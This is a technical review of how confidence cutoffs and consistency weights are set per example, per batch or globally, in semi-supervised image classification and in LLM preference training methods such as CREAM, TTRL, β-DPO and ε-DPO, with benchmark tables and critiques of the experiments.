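On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with few labels, per-class cutoffs accounted for most of the best method's gain over FixMatch (2.5 of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 of 9.3 on CIFAR-100). On STL-10, FlexMatch improved on FixMatch by 6.8 points, and FreeMatch improved on FlexMatch by another 13.6. With thousands of labels, the methods were within about half a point of each other. ReMixMatch, an older method with no confidence cutoff, did better than all of them on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, with 20.0% error.

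On SVHN, FlexMatch more than doubled FixMatch's error. Even with 1,000 labels, its error was 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for FixMatch. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many wrong pseudo-labels FlexMatch accepted early in training, which is consistent with its cutoffs starting near zero. FreeMatch avoided the problem by training first on labeled images alone, then keeping its cutoff between 0.90 and 0.95. Its good SVHN results are therefore close to those of a fixed cutoff. Across all 12 settings, FreeMatch's average error was 3.1 points lower than FlexMatch's, but about two-fifths of that difference came from SVHN.

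Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the rules separately on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, leaving out FreeMatch's extra loss term.

| Cutoff | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 7.5 |
| AdaMatch's batch value | 6.1 |
| FreeMatch's running global value | 6.1 |
| 0.95, adjusted by class as in FreeMatch | 5.1 |
| 0.95, adjusted by class as in FlexMatch | 5.0 |
| Running value, adjusted by class as in FreeMatch | 4.9 |
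| Running value, adjusted by class as in FlexMatch | 8.4 |

Adjusting a fixed cutoff by class produced nearly all of the gain. Making the global cutoff adaptive produced a little over half of it, and using one batch or many to set it made little difference. FreeMatch's results were also similar for λ from 0.9 (averaging over about ten batches) to 0.9999 (about 10,000 batches). The last row shows that two adaptive rules that each help can do worse together than a fixed cutoff.

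A coarser rule did better in one direct comparison, where Chen and colleagues tested a single SoftMatch curve shared by all classes against a separate curve for each class. With 250 labels, the separate curves performed about as well as the shared one, but with 40 they were clearly worse because each class had too few predictions for reliable estimates. This is the variance problem from the vote-counting examples. The separate curves require a mean and a variance for each class, whereas FlexMatch and FreeMatch estimate only one factor per class.

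Per-example cutoffs added less than per-batch cutoffs did. When Li and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the error was 54.9% with FixMatch's global cutoff, 48.0% with AdaMatch's per-batch cutoff and 46.1% with InstanT's per-example cutoff. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the three methods were within 0.2 points of each other, and InstanT had the highest error.

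Some gains may come more from faster learning than from a better final model. On ImageNet with 100 labels per class, FreeMatch had an error of 40.6% and FixMatch 43.7%, but Wang, Chen and colleagues note that these runs were too short. Sohn and colleagues had already reached an error of 28.5% with FixMatch, using slightly more labels and much larger batches.

Better cutoffs may bring little further gain on these benchmarks. *MTSSL* (2026) describes a method that learns its cutoffs during training. Adding it to FreeMatch raised accuracy by 0 to 1.1 points across eight settings.

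### When some classes are rare

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether fixed cutoffs are especially harmful to rare classes, whose examples seldom reach high confidence. The most common class had up to 150 times as many images as the rarest. ABC, in the last two rows, is a separate method that adds a second classifier to correct for the imbalance.

| Error (%), with imbalance | CIFAR-10, 50:1 | CIFAR-10, 150:1 | CIFAR-100, 20:1 | CIFAR-100, 100:1 |
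|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 18.5 | 31.2 | 49.1 | 62.5 |
| FlexMatch | 17.8 | 29.5 | 48.9 | 62.7 |
| FreeMatch | 17.7 | 28.8 | 48.4 | 62.5 |
| FixMatch with ABC | 14.0 | 22.3 | 46.6 | 58.3 |
| FreeMatch with ABC | 13.9 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 58.9 |

Adaptive cutoffs improved results by up to 2.4 points, while ABC reduced FixMatch's error by up to 8.9 points. Once ABC had corrected the class imbalance, FreeMatch had no consistent advantage over a fixed cutoff.

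SoftMatch did somewhat better in separate experiments, with an error of 27.4% on CIFAR-10 at 150:1. It treats all classes as equally common, so it gives more weight to pseudo-labels from classes the model seldom predicts. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better than using the true class frequencies, probably because it counteracts the model's bias toward common classes.

### Do adaptive thresholds still matter with pretrained models?

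Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. A pretrained model starts with useful features, so its first pseudo-labels can be much better. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, using three label counts for each. AdaMatch's accuracy was on average 7.3 points higher than FixMatch's, mostly because of large gains with one or two labels per class. InstanT added another 0.6 points on average. On CIFAR-100, FlexMatch's per-class cutoffs did slightly worse than a fixed cutoff at every label count, and basic pseudo-labeling matched InstanT at 84.3% with 2,500 labels.

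Li and colleagues also tested parts of their method alone and together on STL-10 with 40 labels. Per-example cutoffs alone raised FixMatch's accuracy from 77.7% to 79.9%. Adding AdaMatch's batch value raised it to 81.5%, and adding distribution alignment instead raised it to 83.0%. With all the parts together, accuracy was 85.1%. Distribution alignment, which corrects the balance between classes, helped at least as much as per-example cutoffs, though the margins of error were between 3 and 6 points.

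In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked whether pseudo-labels help pretrained models at all. They chose six harder datasets, including satellite images and medical scans, because pretrained models already do well on the usual benchmarks. They used two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two methods that train only a small number of parameters, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The table averages accuracy over two label budgets for each dataset.

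| Average accuracy (%) | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| All pseudo-labels from one model | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| All pseudo-labels from four models | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

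SoftMatch again beat FlexMatch, and FlexMatch again beat FixMatch, in all four columns. But with DINOv2, all three did worse than training on the labeled images alone, so better thresholds only reduced the loss in accuracy. On three datasets where SoftMatch had done badly, Zhang, Mai and colleagues started it from a model already trained on the labeled images, and it still ended up less accurate than that model.

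The methods in the last two rows use no threshold. A model trains on the labeled images and then labels all the others once. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on the result. Because the labels do not change during this second training run, the copy cannot reinforce its own errors from one step to the next. With labels from a single model, this method beat FixMatch in every column and SoftMatch in three of the four.

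Using four models as labelers was best overall. For each image, Zhang, Mai and colleagues averaged the models' votes into a soft target, so if three of the four predicted "forest", that class got 0.75. They used votes instead of the models' stated probabilities because some models tended to be more confident than others. The soft targets express per-example confidence without a cutoff, and that confidence comes from several models instead of the one being trained. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the soft targets and how much from more accurate labels. The smaller differences between methods are also uncertain, because they chose the training settings without using labels, and accuracy was on average 2.6 points lower than with the best available settings.

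## When a model labels its own preferences, is one consistency score better than many?

A language model that labels its own preferences ranks responses it has just written, often to prompts with no single right answer, whereas a classifier labeling its own training images chooses from a fixed list of classes. Researchers can still measure the language model's consistency by comparing its ranking with an earlier version's or by sampling many answers and counting votes. Some methods keep a separate consistency score for each prompt, and others average the scores into one.

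### Self-rewarding and CREAM

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 2 70B, training with DPO each time. The final model outperformed GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for instruction following, and had also become a better judge.

Smaller models are worse at grading. When Wang and colleagues asked a Llama-3 model of about 8 billion parameters to grade its own responses, one round of training lowered its average accuracy on five tests from 80.24% to 77.62%. Their method, CREAM, instead scores a response by how much likelier it has become since the original model:

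score = log π(response) − log π₀(response)

For each prompt, the current model writes five responses. CREAM ranks them by the current model's scores and again by the previous model's. It then compares the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts how many of the ten possible pairs are in the same order in both:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / 10

C = (τ + 1) / 2

C is therefore the share of pairs on which the two models agree. If one model ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, they disagree on two pairs, so τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8. CREAM averages C over all the prompts in the round. It pairs the current model's highest-ranked response with its lowest-ranked one and trains on

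C × DPO loss + (1 − C) × DPO loss with the label reversed

Every pair therefore has the same soft target, C.

### The direct comparison

Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which each prompt kept its own C. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests, which cover science, common sense and school mathematics. All the runs started from the 80.24% model.

| Llama-3, average accuracy (%) | After round one | After round two |
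|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| DPO loss × 0.5 | 80.62 | 81.10 |
| DPO loss × 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 |
| C set by hand | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| Each prompt's own C | 81.16 | 82.24 |
| Average C | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Average C, but no softening for prompts with C above 0.9 | 81.73 | 83.38 |

Using the average consistency score beat using individual scores by 0.56 points after round one and 1.13 after round two. Both did better than plain self-rewarding, which uses no consistency score.

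The mixed rule in the last row is less of a compromise between levels than it looks, because C moves in steps of 0.1 and only perfect agreement exceeds 0.9. Lower cutoffs exempted more prompts from softening and did worse, so a high individual score was evidently not a good reason to trust a label completely. Accuracy after round two was 82.27% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 81.34% with a cutoff of 0.1.

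Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the multiplier results give a rough idea of the noise. They trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant should have changed very little. But weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave first-round accuracies that differed by up to 0.67 points, more than the first-round gap between training with the average score and training with individual scores. The second-round gap is larger, and the model trained with the average did better on all five tests, but those tests all compare the same two models.

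The results with hand-set values support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, so one of the values must have been within 0.1 of the measured average in each round. The hand-set version still finished round one 0.83 points behind, and such a small difference in a shared target seems unlikely to explain that gap. By round two, the measured C had an additional advantage if the hand-set one stayed fixed, because agreement between successive models had risen.

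The evidence that CREAM improves on plain self-rewarding is stronger. After five rounds of preference training, plain self-rewarding had fallen to 68.59%, while CREAM was at 82.73%. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered accuracy from 49.35% to 40.08%, while CREAM raised it to 50.51%. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. But Wang and colleagues compared average and individual scores only on Llama-3.

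### Is variance the reason?

Wang and colleagues attribute the average's advantage to its lower variance, and their figures support this. If two rankings of five responses were unrelated, C would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Some of the ten comparisons share responses, so C varies as much as it would with only about six independent comparisons.

In a round where C averaged 0.39, its standard deviation across prompts was 0.21. Chance could therefore account for nearly all the differences between prompts, and the shrinkage formula would give each prompt's own score only about 5% of the weight. Where C averaged 0.92, its standard deviation was 0.09, which is also about what chance would produce, even with ten fully independent comparisons.

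The individual score is also a poor measure of its label. Training uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, but C depends on all ten pairs. If the two models disagree only on the order of the second and third responses, C falls by 0.1, although the training pair is unaffected.

These figures make it plausible that individual scores add mostly noise. But that noise may not have caused the drop in accuracy, since errors in soft targets can partly cancel across similar prompts.

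### When C falls below 0.5

Another explanation is that a low score can reverse a label rather than just soften it, because a soft target below 0.5 teaches the model to prefer the response it ranked lower. In the mathematical argument behind CREAM, C stays between 0.5 and 1, but the measured C can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues give this distribution for CREAM's first round:

| C | Share of prompts |
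|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 14% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 33% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 31% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 17% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5% |

About 46% of prompts are in the two lowest bands. With individual scores, a prompt with C = 0.1 starts with a push of −0.4, which reverses its label and is as strong as the push in the correct direction for C = 0.9. With the average of 0.39, every prompt starts with a push of −0.11, which reverses all the labels slightly.

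Low agreement in this round may be weak evidence about the quality of the labels. The original model has no earlier version to use as a reference, so CREAM ranks the responses by the original model's log-probability alone. The current model's score subtracts that same log-probability. A response that is likely under the original model therefore tends to rank higher in the original model's list and lower in the current model's, which could push C below 0.5 even if the labels are good.

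Reversal and variance could both contribute, because noise produces many extreme scores and the loss treats the lowest ones as evidence for the opposite label. Replacing every C below 0.5 with 0.5 would help separate the two explanations, but none of the reported variants does this. Reversal is a weaker explanation for the second round, when only 0.1% of prompts in the CREAM run had a C below 0.4. The individual-score run might have had more such prompts, and it started that round from a weaker model.

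The first-round figure is somewhat uncertain, because another table gives the agreement between successive models as 0.39 under plain self-rewarding and 0.73 under CREAM. If training used 0.39, CREAM improved accuracy while training slightly against its own labels. That would make it hard to attribute the first-round gain to more reliable preferences.

Measuring agreement with a better model can help, at least when the model being trained is weaker. When Wang and colleagues used an external reward model for this instead of the original model, Llama-2's first-round accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, while Llama-3's barely changed. *ConsistRM* (2026) also uses agreement with earlier rounds, but to choose the preference labels instead of softening them all equally.

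### Votes on answers

Individual scores have done better on mathematics problems, where a program can check whether two responses give the same final answer. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sampled eight responses per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. They paired a response that gave the most common answer with one that gave the least common, and weighted the loss by

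w = (votes for the preferred answer − votes for the rejected answer) / 8

With six votes against one, w is 0.625. In a tie, w is 0. It is never negative, so it cannot reverse a label.

The unweighted version uses w = 1 for the same pairs, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a global weight. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, round one | GSM8K, round two | MATH, round one | MATH, round two |
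|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, unweighted | 58.5 | 62.6 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| One answer, weighted | 61.0 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Majority of eight, unweighted | 69.1 | 69.9 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| Majority of eight, weighted | 71.5 | 71.1 | 25.7 | 24.6 |

Weighting helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. It lowered majority-vote accuracy on MATH by 1 point in round two.

Both versions used per-problem votes to filter the data. On MATH, requiring at least half the votes for the most common answer gave 1,800 training pairs and 17.4% accuracy. Requiring only a tenth gave 6,700 pairs and 15.4% accuracy. A stricter cutoff of 70% left fewer than 700 pairs, and accuracy fell to 14.8%, close to the untrained model's 14.5%. Vote margins can therefore add information even after filtering, but the comparison didn't include a method that ignores individual votes entirely.

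Even eight votes can be more informative than CREAM's ten comparisons, because correct answers to a mathematics problem agree, while wrong ones are often scattered. Prasad and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between vote share and accuracy. They also used the vote margin as a multiplier, so a low score reduced a pair's influence instead of setting a low target. The difference from CREAM could come from better scores, a safer way of using them, or both.

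### Majority votes as rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on unlabeled questions, often the test questions themselves. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each question many times, and an answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

This rule appears to treat every question equally, but it has a built-in weight. If a share f of the answers match the majority, the total push toward that answer is proportional to

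f × (1 − f)

With 16 answers, an 8–8 split between the chosen answer and the rest gives 0.25, while a 15–1 split gives 0.06. The evenly split question therefore influences training about four times as much. Some implementations divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the ratio to about two. Unanimous questions have no influence. A weight that rises with agreement partly offsets this emphasis on uncertain questions.

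Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that separate confidence values may be unnecessary because a training step combines many questions. They found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question at practical batch sizes. If errors differ randomly between questions, they largely cancel. Flipping each reward independently with probability ε leaves an average update of

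(1 − 2ε) × the update from correct rewards

At ε = 0.2, the average update points in the right direction but is 60% of its usual size. Errors that follow a shared pattern add up instead of canceling out.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on the same answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured the cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no alignment.

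| Errors in the reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips chosen by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips chosen by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because it corrects for sampling noise. At the same error rate, random mistakes left the direction intact, but mistakes linked to response length nearly destroyed it. In a separate 4-billion-parameter model, one majority-vote update was expected to improve performance on 82% of the questions where the majority answer was wrong.

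This is a strong argument for looking beyond individual labels, but the experiment didn't compare confidence weights. Matching directions at one step doesn't guarantee the same result after training. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-generated rewards and to 84.5% with correct ones. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than independent ones would have. Wilson and colleagues suggest that repeated training on the same questions could make this worse.

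### Soft votes and collapse

Longer runs can fail because training rewards agreement, even on wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealized training, majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the model's most common answer to 1 whether or not it is correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems. On one problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but every sample ended in 0 and so received the full reward. Per-question agreement was then perfect but misleading, and an average across questions would have been equally misleading.

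Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, used finer weights to prevent this. They sampled 16 answers per question and made three changes to majority voting:

- **Soft votes.** Every distinct answer serves as a possible label, with more weight for answers that have more votes.
- **A penalty for scattered answers.** If no answer gets at least three votes, training makes all the sampled responses less likely.
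- **Fixed question weights.** Questions on which the original model agreed with itself more often get larger updates. The weights never change, so growing agreement during training cannot inflate them.

The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four mathematics tests and two science tests.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 42.2 |
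| RESTRAIN | 51.0 |
| RESTRAIN without soft votes | 37.5 |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN without fixed question weights | 47.7 |
| Correct labels | 51.4 |

Soft votes made the largest difference, and training collapsed quickly without them. Training collapsed even earlier when every distinct answer got equal weight, so keeping minority answers was not enough on its own. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a majority vote discards useful information about the other answers.

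The question weights are closer to the choice tested in CREAM, and their benefit was much less general. Removing them lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on one science test and 3.2 on the other. The average on the four mathematics tests was almost unchanged, even though all the training questions were mathematical. Yu and colleagues also found that fixed weights worked better than weights updated during training.

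Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared a per-question setting with a constant one more directly. They sampled 32 answers per question and built preference pairs from them. Within each question, a pair's weight was proportional to

p^(1/b), where b = base value × share of answers matching the majority

Here p is the model's current preference probability for the pair. When agreement is low, b is smaller, and pairs the model already orders as labeled get more of the weight. These pairs have small gradients, so the update is smaller. For two pairs with p = 0.8 and p = 0.4, reducing b from 1 to 0.5 changes their weights from 67% and 33% to 80% and 20%. The weighted average of 1 − p, which scales the gradient, falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

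On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the constant b with the per-question one raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 72.3% to 73.3% on 500 MATH problems. But the per-question version could only lower b from the base value that the constant version used for every question, so some of the gain may have come from a smaller b overall. A constant equal to the average of the per-question values would have been a fairer comparison.

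The method is designed to handle votes that could easily have gone the other way. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority is wrong in 32% of samples of five answers, but in only 15% of samples of 25. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, going from five answers to 25 raises the chance of a wrong majority from 68% to 85%. More votes make the score more precise in both cases, but in the second case the score usually favors the wrong answer.

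## Is setting the value per batch a good compromise?

A batch average is less noisy than the individual scores in it, and unlike a fixed global value, it can change as the model learns. AdaMatch and FreeMatch use such averages to set pseudo-label cutoffs. For preference pairs, the most direct test is β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch instead of keeping it constant as DPO does.

### How β-DPO works

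In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) started with Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people had chosen the better of two replies. They called these pairs "low gap" because the two replies are usually similar. To make "high gap" pairs, they replaced the rejected reply with one from a small language model. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and measured its win rate, how often GPT-4 preferred its reply to the one people had chosen. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs but raised it on high-gap pairs.

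β-DPO tries to give each kind of data a suitable β without knowing which pairs are which. It uses the reward gap M, which is the DPO margin computed with a base value β₀, usually 0.1. The gap is large when training has already moved the model far towards the preferred reply. The rule for a single pair is

β for the pair = β₀ × [1 + α × (M − M₀)]

M₀ is a running mean of the gaps, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. The batch version replaces M with the average gap in the batch, so every pair in the batch gets the same β. Each batch updates M₀ to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch average.

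Suppose α is 0.6 and M₀ is 1. Under the per-pair rule, a pair with a gap of 2 gets a β of 0.16, and one with a gap of 0 gets 0.04. Under the batch rule, every pair in a batch with an average gap of 1.2 gets a β of 0.112.

The full method also drops 20% of each batch. It chooses which pairs to keep at random, with weights proportional to

e^(−(M − M₀)² / (2σ²))

where σ is a running standard deviation of the gaps. A pair two standard deviations from the mean has about a seventh of the weight of a pair at the mean. Wu and colleagues argue that pairs with very large gaps have little left to teach, while very negative gaps may indicate labeling errors.

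### What β changes

β controls how far the model may move from its reference copy. It is not a label probability, because DPO pushes p towards 1 whatever the value of β. Experiments with β are therefore only indirect evidence about where to set confidence. The dialogue labels also came from people, not from a model.

β has a second effect, which *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) tries to remove: it multiplies the gradient. Let h be the DPO margin divided by β. The push on h is

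β × (1 − p)

At h = 0, a β of 0.5 produces an update five times as strong as a β of 0.1 does. By h = 10, its update is only an eighth as strong, because its p is already above 0.99. This may explain why descriptions of β conflict. Wu and colleagues associate a high β with cautious updates, while *SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets β for each pair in advance by analyzing the pair's meaning, associates a high β with stronger updates.

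The second effect makes the levels harder to compare. If each pair has its own β, pairs with a high β dominate the early gradient, much as if they had larger loss weights. A β shared by the whole batch leaves the pairs' relative weights unchanged at the start of training.

### The three-way comparison

Wu and colleagues mixed low-gap and high-gap pairs and compared a single β with per-pair and per-batch values.

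| Win rate (%) | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One β (plain DPO) | 50.17 | 29.15 |
| β per pair | 49.18 | 16.82 |
| β per batch | 57.68 | 34.92 |

The batch version did best in both mixtures. The per-pair version was slightly worse than a single β in the first and 12 points worse in the second. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which can receive extreme β values and then distort the updates. The reward gaps were also more spread out after training with per-pair values.

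However, the three versions may not have filtered the data in the same way. Plain DPO has no filter, β-DPO normally includes one, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether they used one for the per-pair version. Their tests on the original dialogue data show how much filtering could matter.

| Win rate (%) | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
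| Batch β only | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| Filter only | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| Both | 30.18 | 57.07 |

On the smaller model, the filter alone added 2.8 points and the batch β alone added 1.0. On the larger model, the filter added 1.9 points and the batch β added 3.7. Some of the batch version's lead over a single β in the mixed data could therefore come from filtering. If the per-pair version had no filter, its large loss could be partly due to outliers that the filter would have removed.

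A second comparison gave the same ranking. Wu and colleagues took the gaps from separate reward models instead of the model being trained, and adjusted β in SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Gaps from PairRM | Gaps from ArmoRM |
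|---|---|---|
| One β | 44.70 | 53.70 |
| β per pair | 43.84 | 49.05 |
| β per batch | 45.65 | 54.86 |

The batch version gained only about 1 point over a single β here, and some of that gain could come from its filter. The per-pair version lost 0.9 points with one reward model and 4.7 with the other. Both comparisons are therefore stronger evidence against this particular per-pair rule than for batch averages.

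It is also unclear why a batch average should help with mixed data. If 40% of pairs are high-gap, almost all random batches of 64 contain between 28% and 52% of them. The batches therefore have similar averages, and all pairs in a batch share one β, so the method can't give high-gap and low-gap pairs the different values that the first experiment suggested they need.

### A small step for each pair

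Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, returned to per-pair values but kept them close together. Their method, ε-DPO, starts each step with a shared β and considers two alternatives for every pair:

lower value = β/(1 + ε), higher value = β/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the two alternative values of β are about 1% below and above the shared value. The method lowers β for a pair if a model trained with the lower value would favor the preferred reply more clearly, and raises it if one trained with the higher value would. If neither direction gives a consistent improvement, it keeps the shared value.

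Training a model for each alternative β would be impractical, so ε-DPO approximates those models. It moves the current model's raw next-word scores 1% further from the reference copy's scores to approximate a model trained with a lower β, or 1% closer for a higher β. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so this requires no extra passes through either model.

The average of the per-pair values then becomes the shared β for the next step. Suppose β is 0.01 and, in a batch of 128 pairs, 60 step down, 40 step up and 28 stay. The new shared value is 0.009985. These small changes can add up. If every pair stepped down 100 times in a row, β would fall by 63%.

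Lee and colleagues tested ε-DPO on preference pairs with machine-generated labels from PairRM. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model.

| Win rate (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from plain DPO's 26.8% to 35.6%.

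Lee and colleagues copied the β-DPO scores from Wu and colleagues instead of rerunning the method, and they tried four learning rates and three values of ε for their own method, ε-DPO. The two papers' scores for plain DPO agree closely on Llama-3, which makes the comparison more credible. On Mistral they differ by 5.8 points, so differences in setup can change scores by more than the 3-point gap between β-DPO and ε-DPO.

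ε-DPO and β-DPO often adjust β in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found that the average gap was smaller for pairs where ε-DPO would raise β than for pairs where it would lower β, whereas β-DPO gives pairs with small gaps a lower β. Lee and colleagues also question whether the gap measures quality. In one pair about the singer Bessie Smith, the preferred reply offered only links while the rejected one attempted a biography. The label looks wrong, but the gap was 88.0, one of the largest. In another pair, about baking baguettes, the preferred reply was clearly better because the rejected one mentioned a guide without providing it, but the gap was −43.2. Both methods did better than plain DPO even though they disagree about which pairs need a higher or lower β, so their results are weak evidence that either one identifies the pairs that need a different β.

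### Level or size of adjustment?

The results are easier to reconcile if the size of the adjustment to β matters more than whether it is set per pair or per batch. In ε-DPO, the values for two pairs in the same step can differ by at most 2%. Such small differences seem unlikely to have much direct effect, so the gain may come mainly from changes in the shared β. Using the shared value for every pair would test this, but Lee and colleagues don't report that experiment.

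In β-DPO, by contrast, per-pair values can vary widely. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and α is 0.6, the per-pair β has a standard deviation of 0.12, larger than the base value of 0.1. For the 20% of pairs whose gaps are more than 1.67 below M₀, the formula gives a negative β, which trains the model towards the rejected reply. CREAM's individual scores had a similar problem when they fell below 0.5.

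The average of 64 independent gaps has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the batch β would have a standard deviation of 0.015 and almost never be negative. Changing from per-pair to batch values made the adjustments eight times smaller as well as coarser. A fairer test would shrink the per-pair adjustments by dividing α by eight, or limit each pair's β to the range of the batch values.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) provides some evidence that limits matter. Rho criticizes β-DPO for using one compromise value in mixed batches, for allowing negative β values and for discarding data. The alternative, MADPO, trains a reward model on the preference pairs, then sets a loss multiplier for each pair from the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. When the reward model agrees with the label, the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 2. When it strongly disagrees, MADPO sets the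 multiplier to 1, because the usual formula could give an enormous value, such as 147 for a gap of −10.

On summaries of Reddit posts, MADPO's wins over β-DPO exceeded its losses by 2.2 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over plain DPO was 31 to 35 points. The comparison with β-DPO doesn't isolate the effect of setting the value per example instead of per batch, because MADPO also used a separate reward model and applied multipliers rather than changing β.

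Rho's stress test is more informative on this question. It reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with large gaps, and turned off the usual gradient clipping. Gradients spiked by orders of magnitude without the cap on multipliers, but stayed close to those of plain DPO with it. Both versions used per-pair weights, so the level at which weights were set could not explain the difference. But the test measured only gradients, and such large errors are much more damaging than ordinary label noise.

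*AdaDPO* (2026), which also adapts its coefficients to each pair, found that training became unstable only when their upper limit exceeded 5. Several of the researchers behind β-DPO have since focused more on differences between pairs. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues criticize SimPO for using the same target margin for every pair, however strong the preference.

### A threshold that splits each batch in half

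Batch statistics can also determine which labels a model overrides. In 2023, researchers studying weak teachers introduced the auxiliary confidence loss for training strong students. For a yes-or-no task, the target mixes the teacher's label with the student's hardened prediction, as in hard bootstrapping. The weight on the student's prediction, w, is global. It rises from 0 during the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method sets this threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half the examples count as "yes".

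Suppose a student assigns "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to four examples. The threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the hardened predictions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the teacher's label for the third example is 0.6 and w is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Both models rated "yes" as more likely, but the target favors "no". That is an improvement if the student predicts "yes" too often, and an error if the batch happens to contain more than two real "yes" answers.

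The loss had a large effect on language tasks when the teacher was much smaller than the student. The researchers took the accuracy gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the student closed. With the smallest teacher and largest student, the loss raised the median share closed across 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the teacher were 60% accurate and the strong model 90%, this would raise the student's accuracy from 67.5% to about 84%. The student also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But with smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

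Little of this gain seems to come from the batch threshold. Splitting each batch in half had little or no effect for most models and datasets, but helped substantially in a few cases. The rule also assumes that half the correct answers are "yes", and the researchers balanced their datasets to make this true. For preference pairs, it requires the better response to be listed first about half the time.

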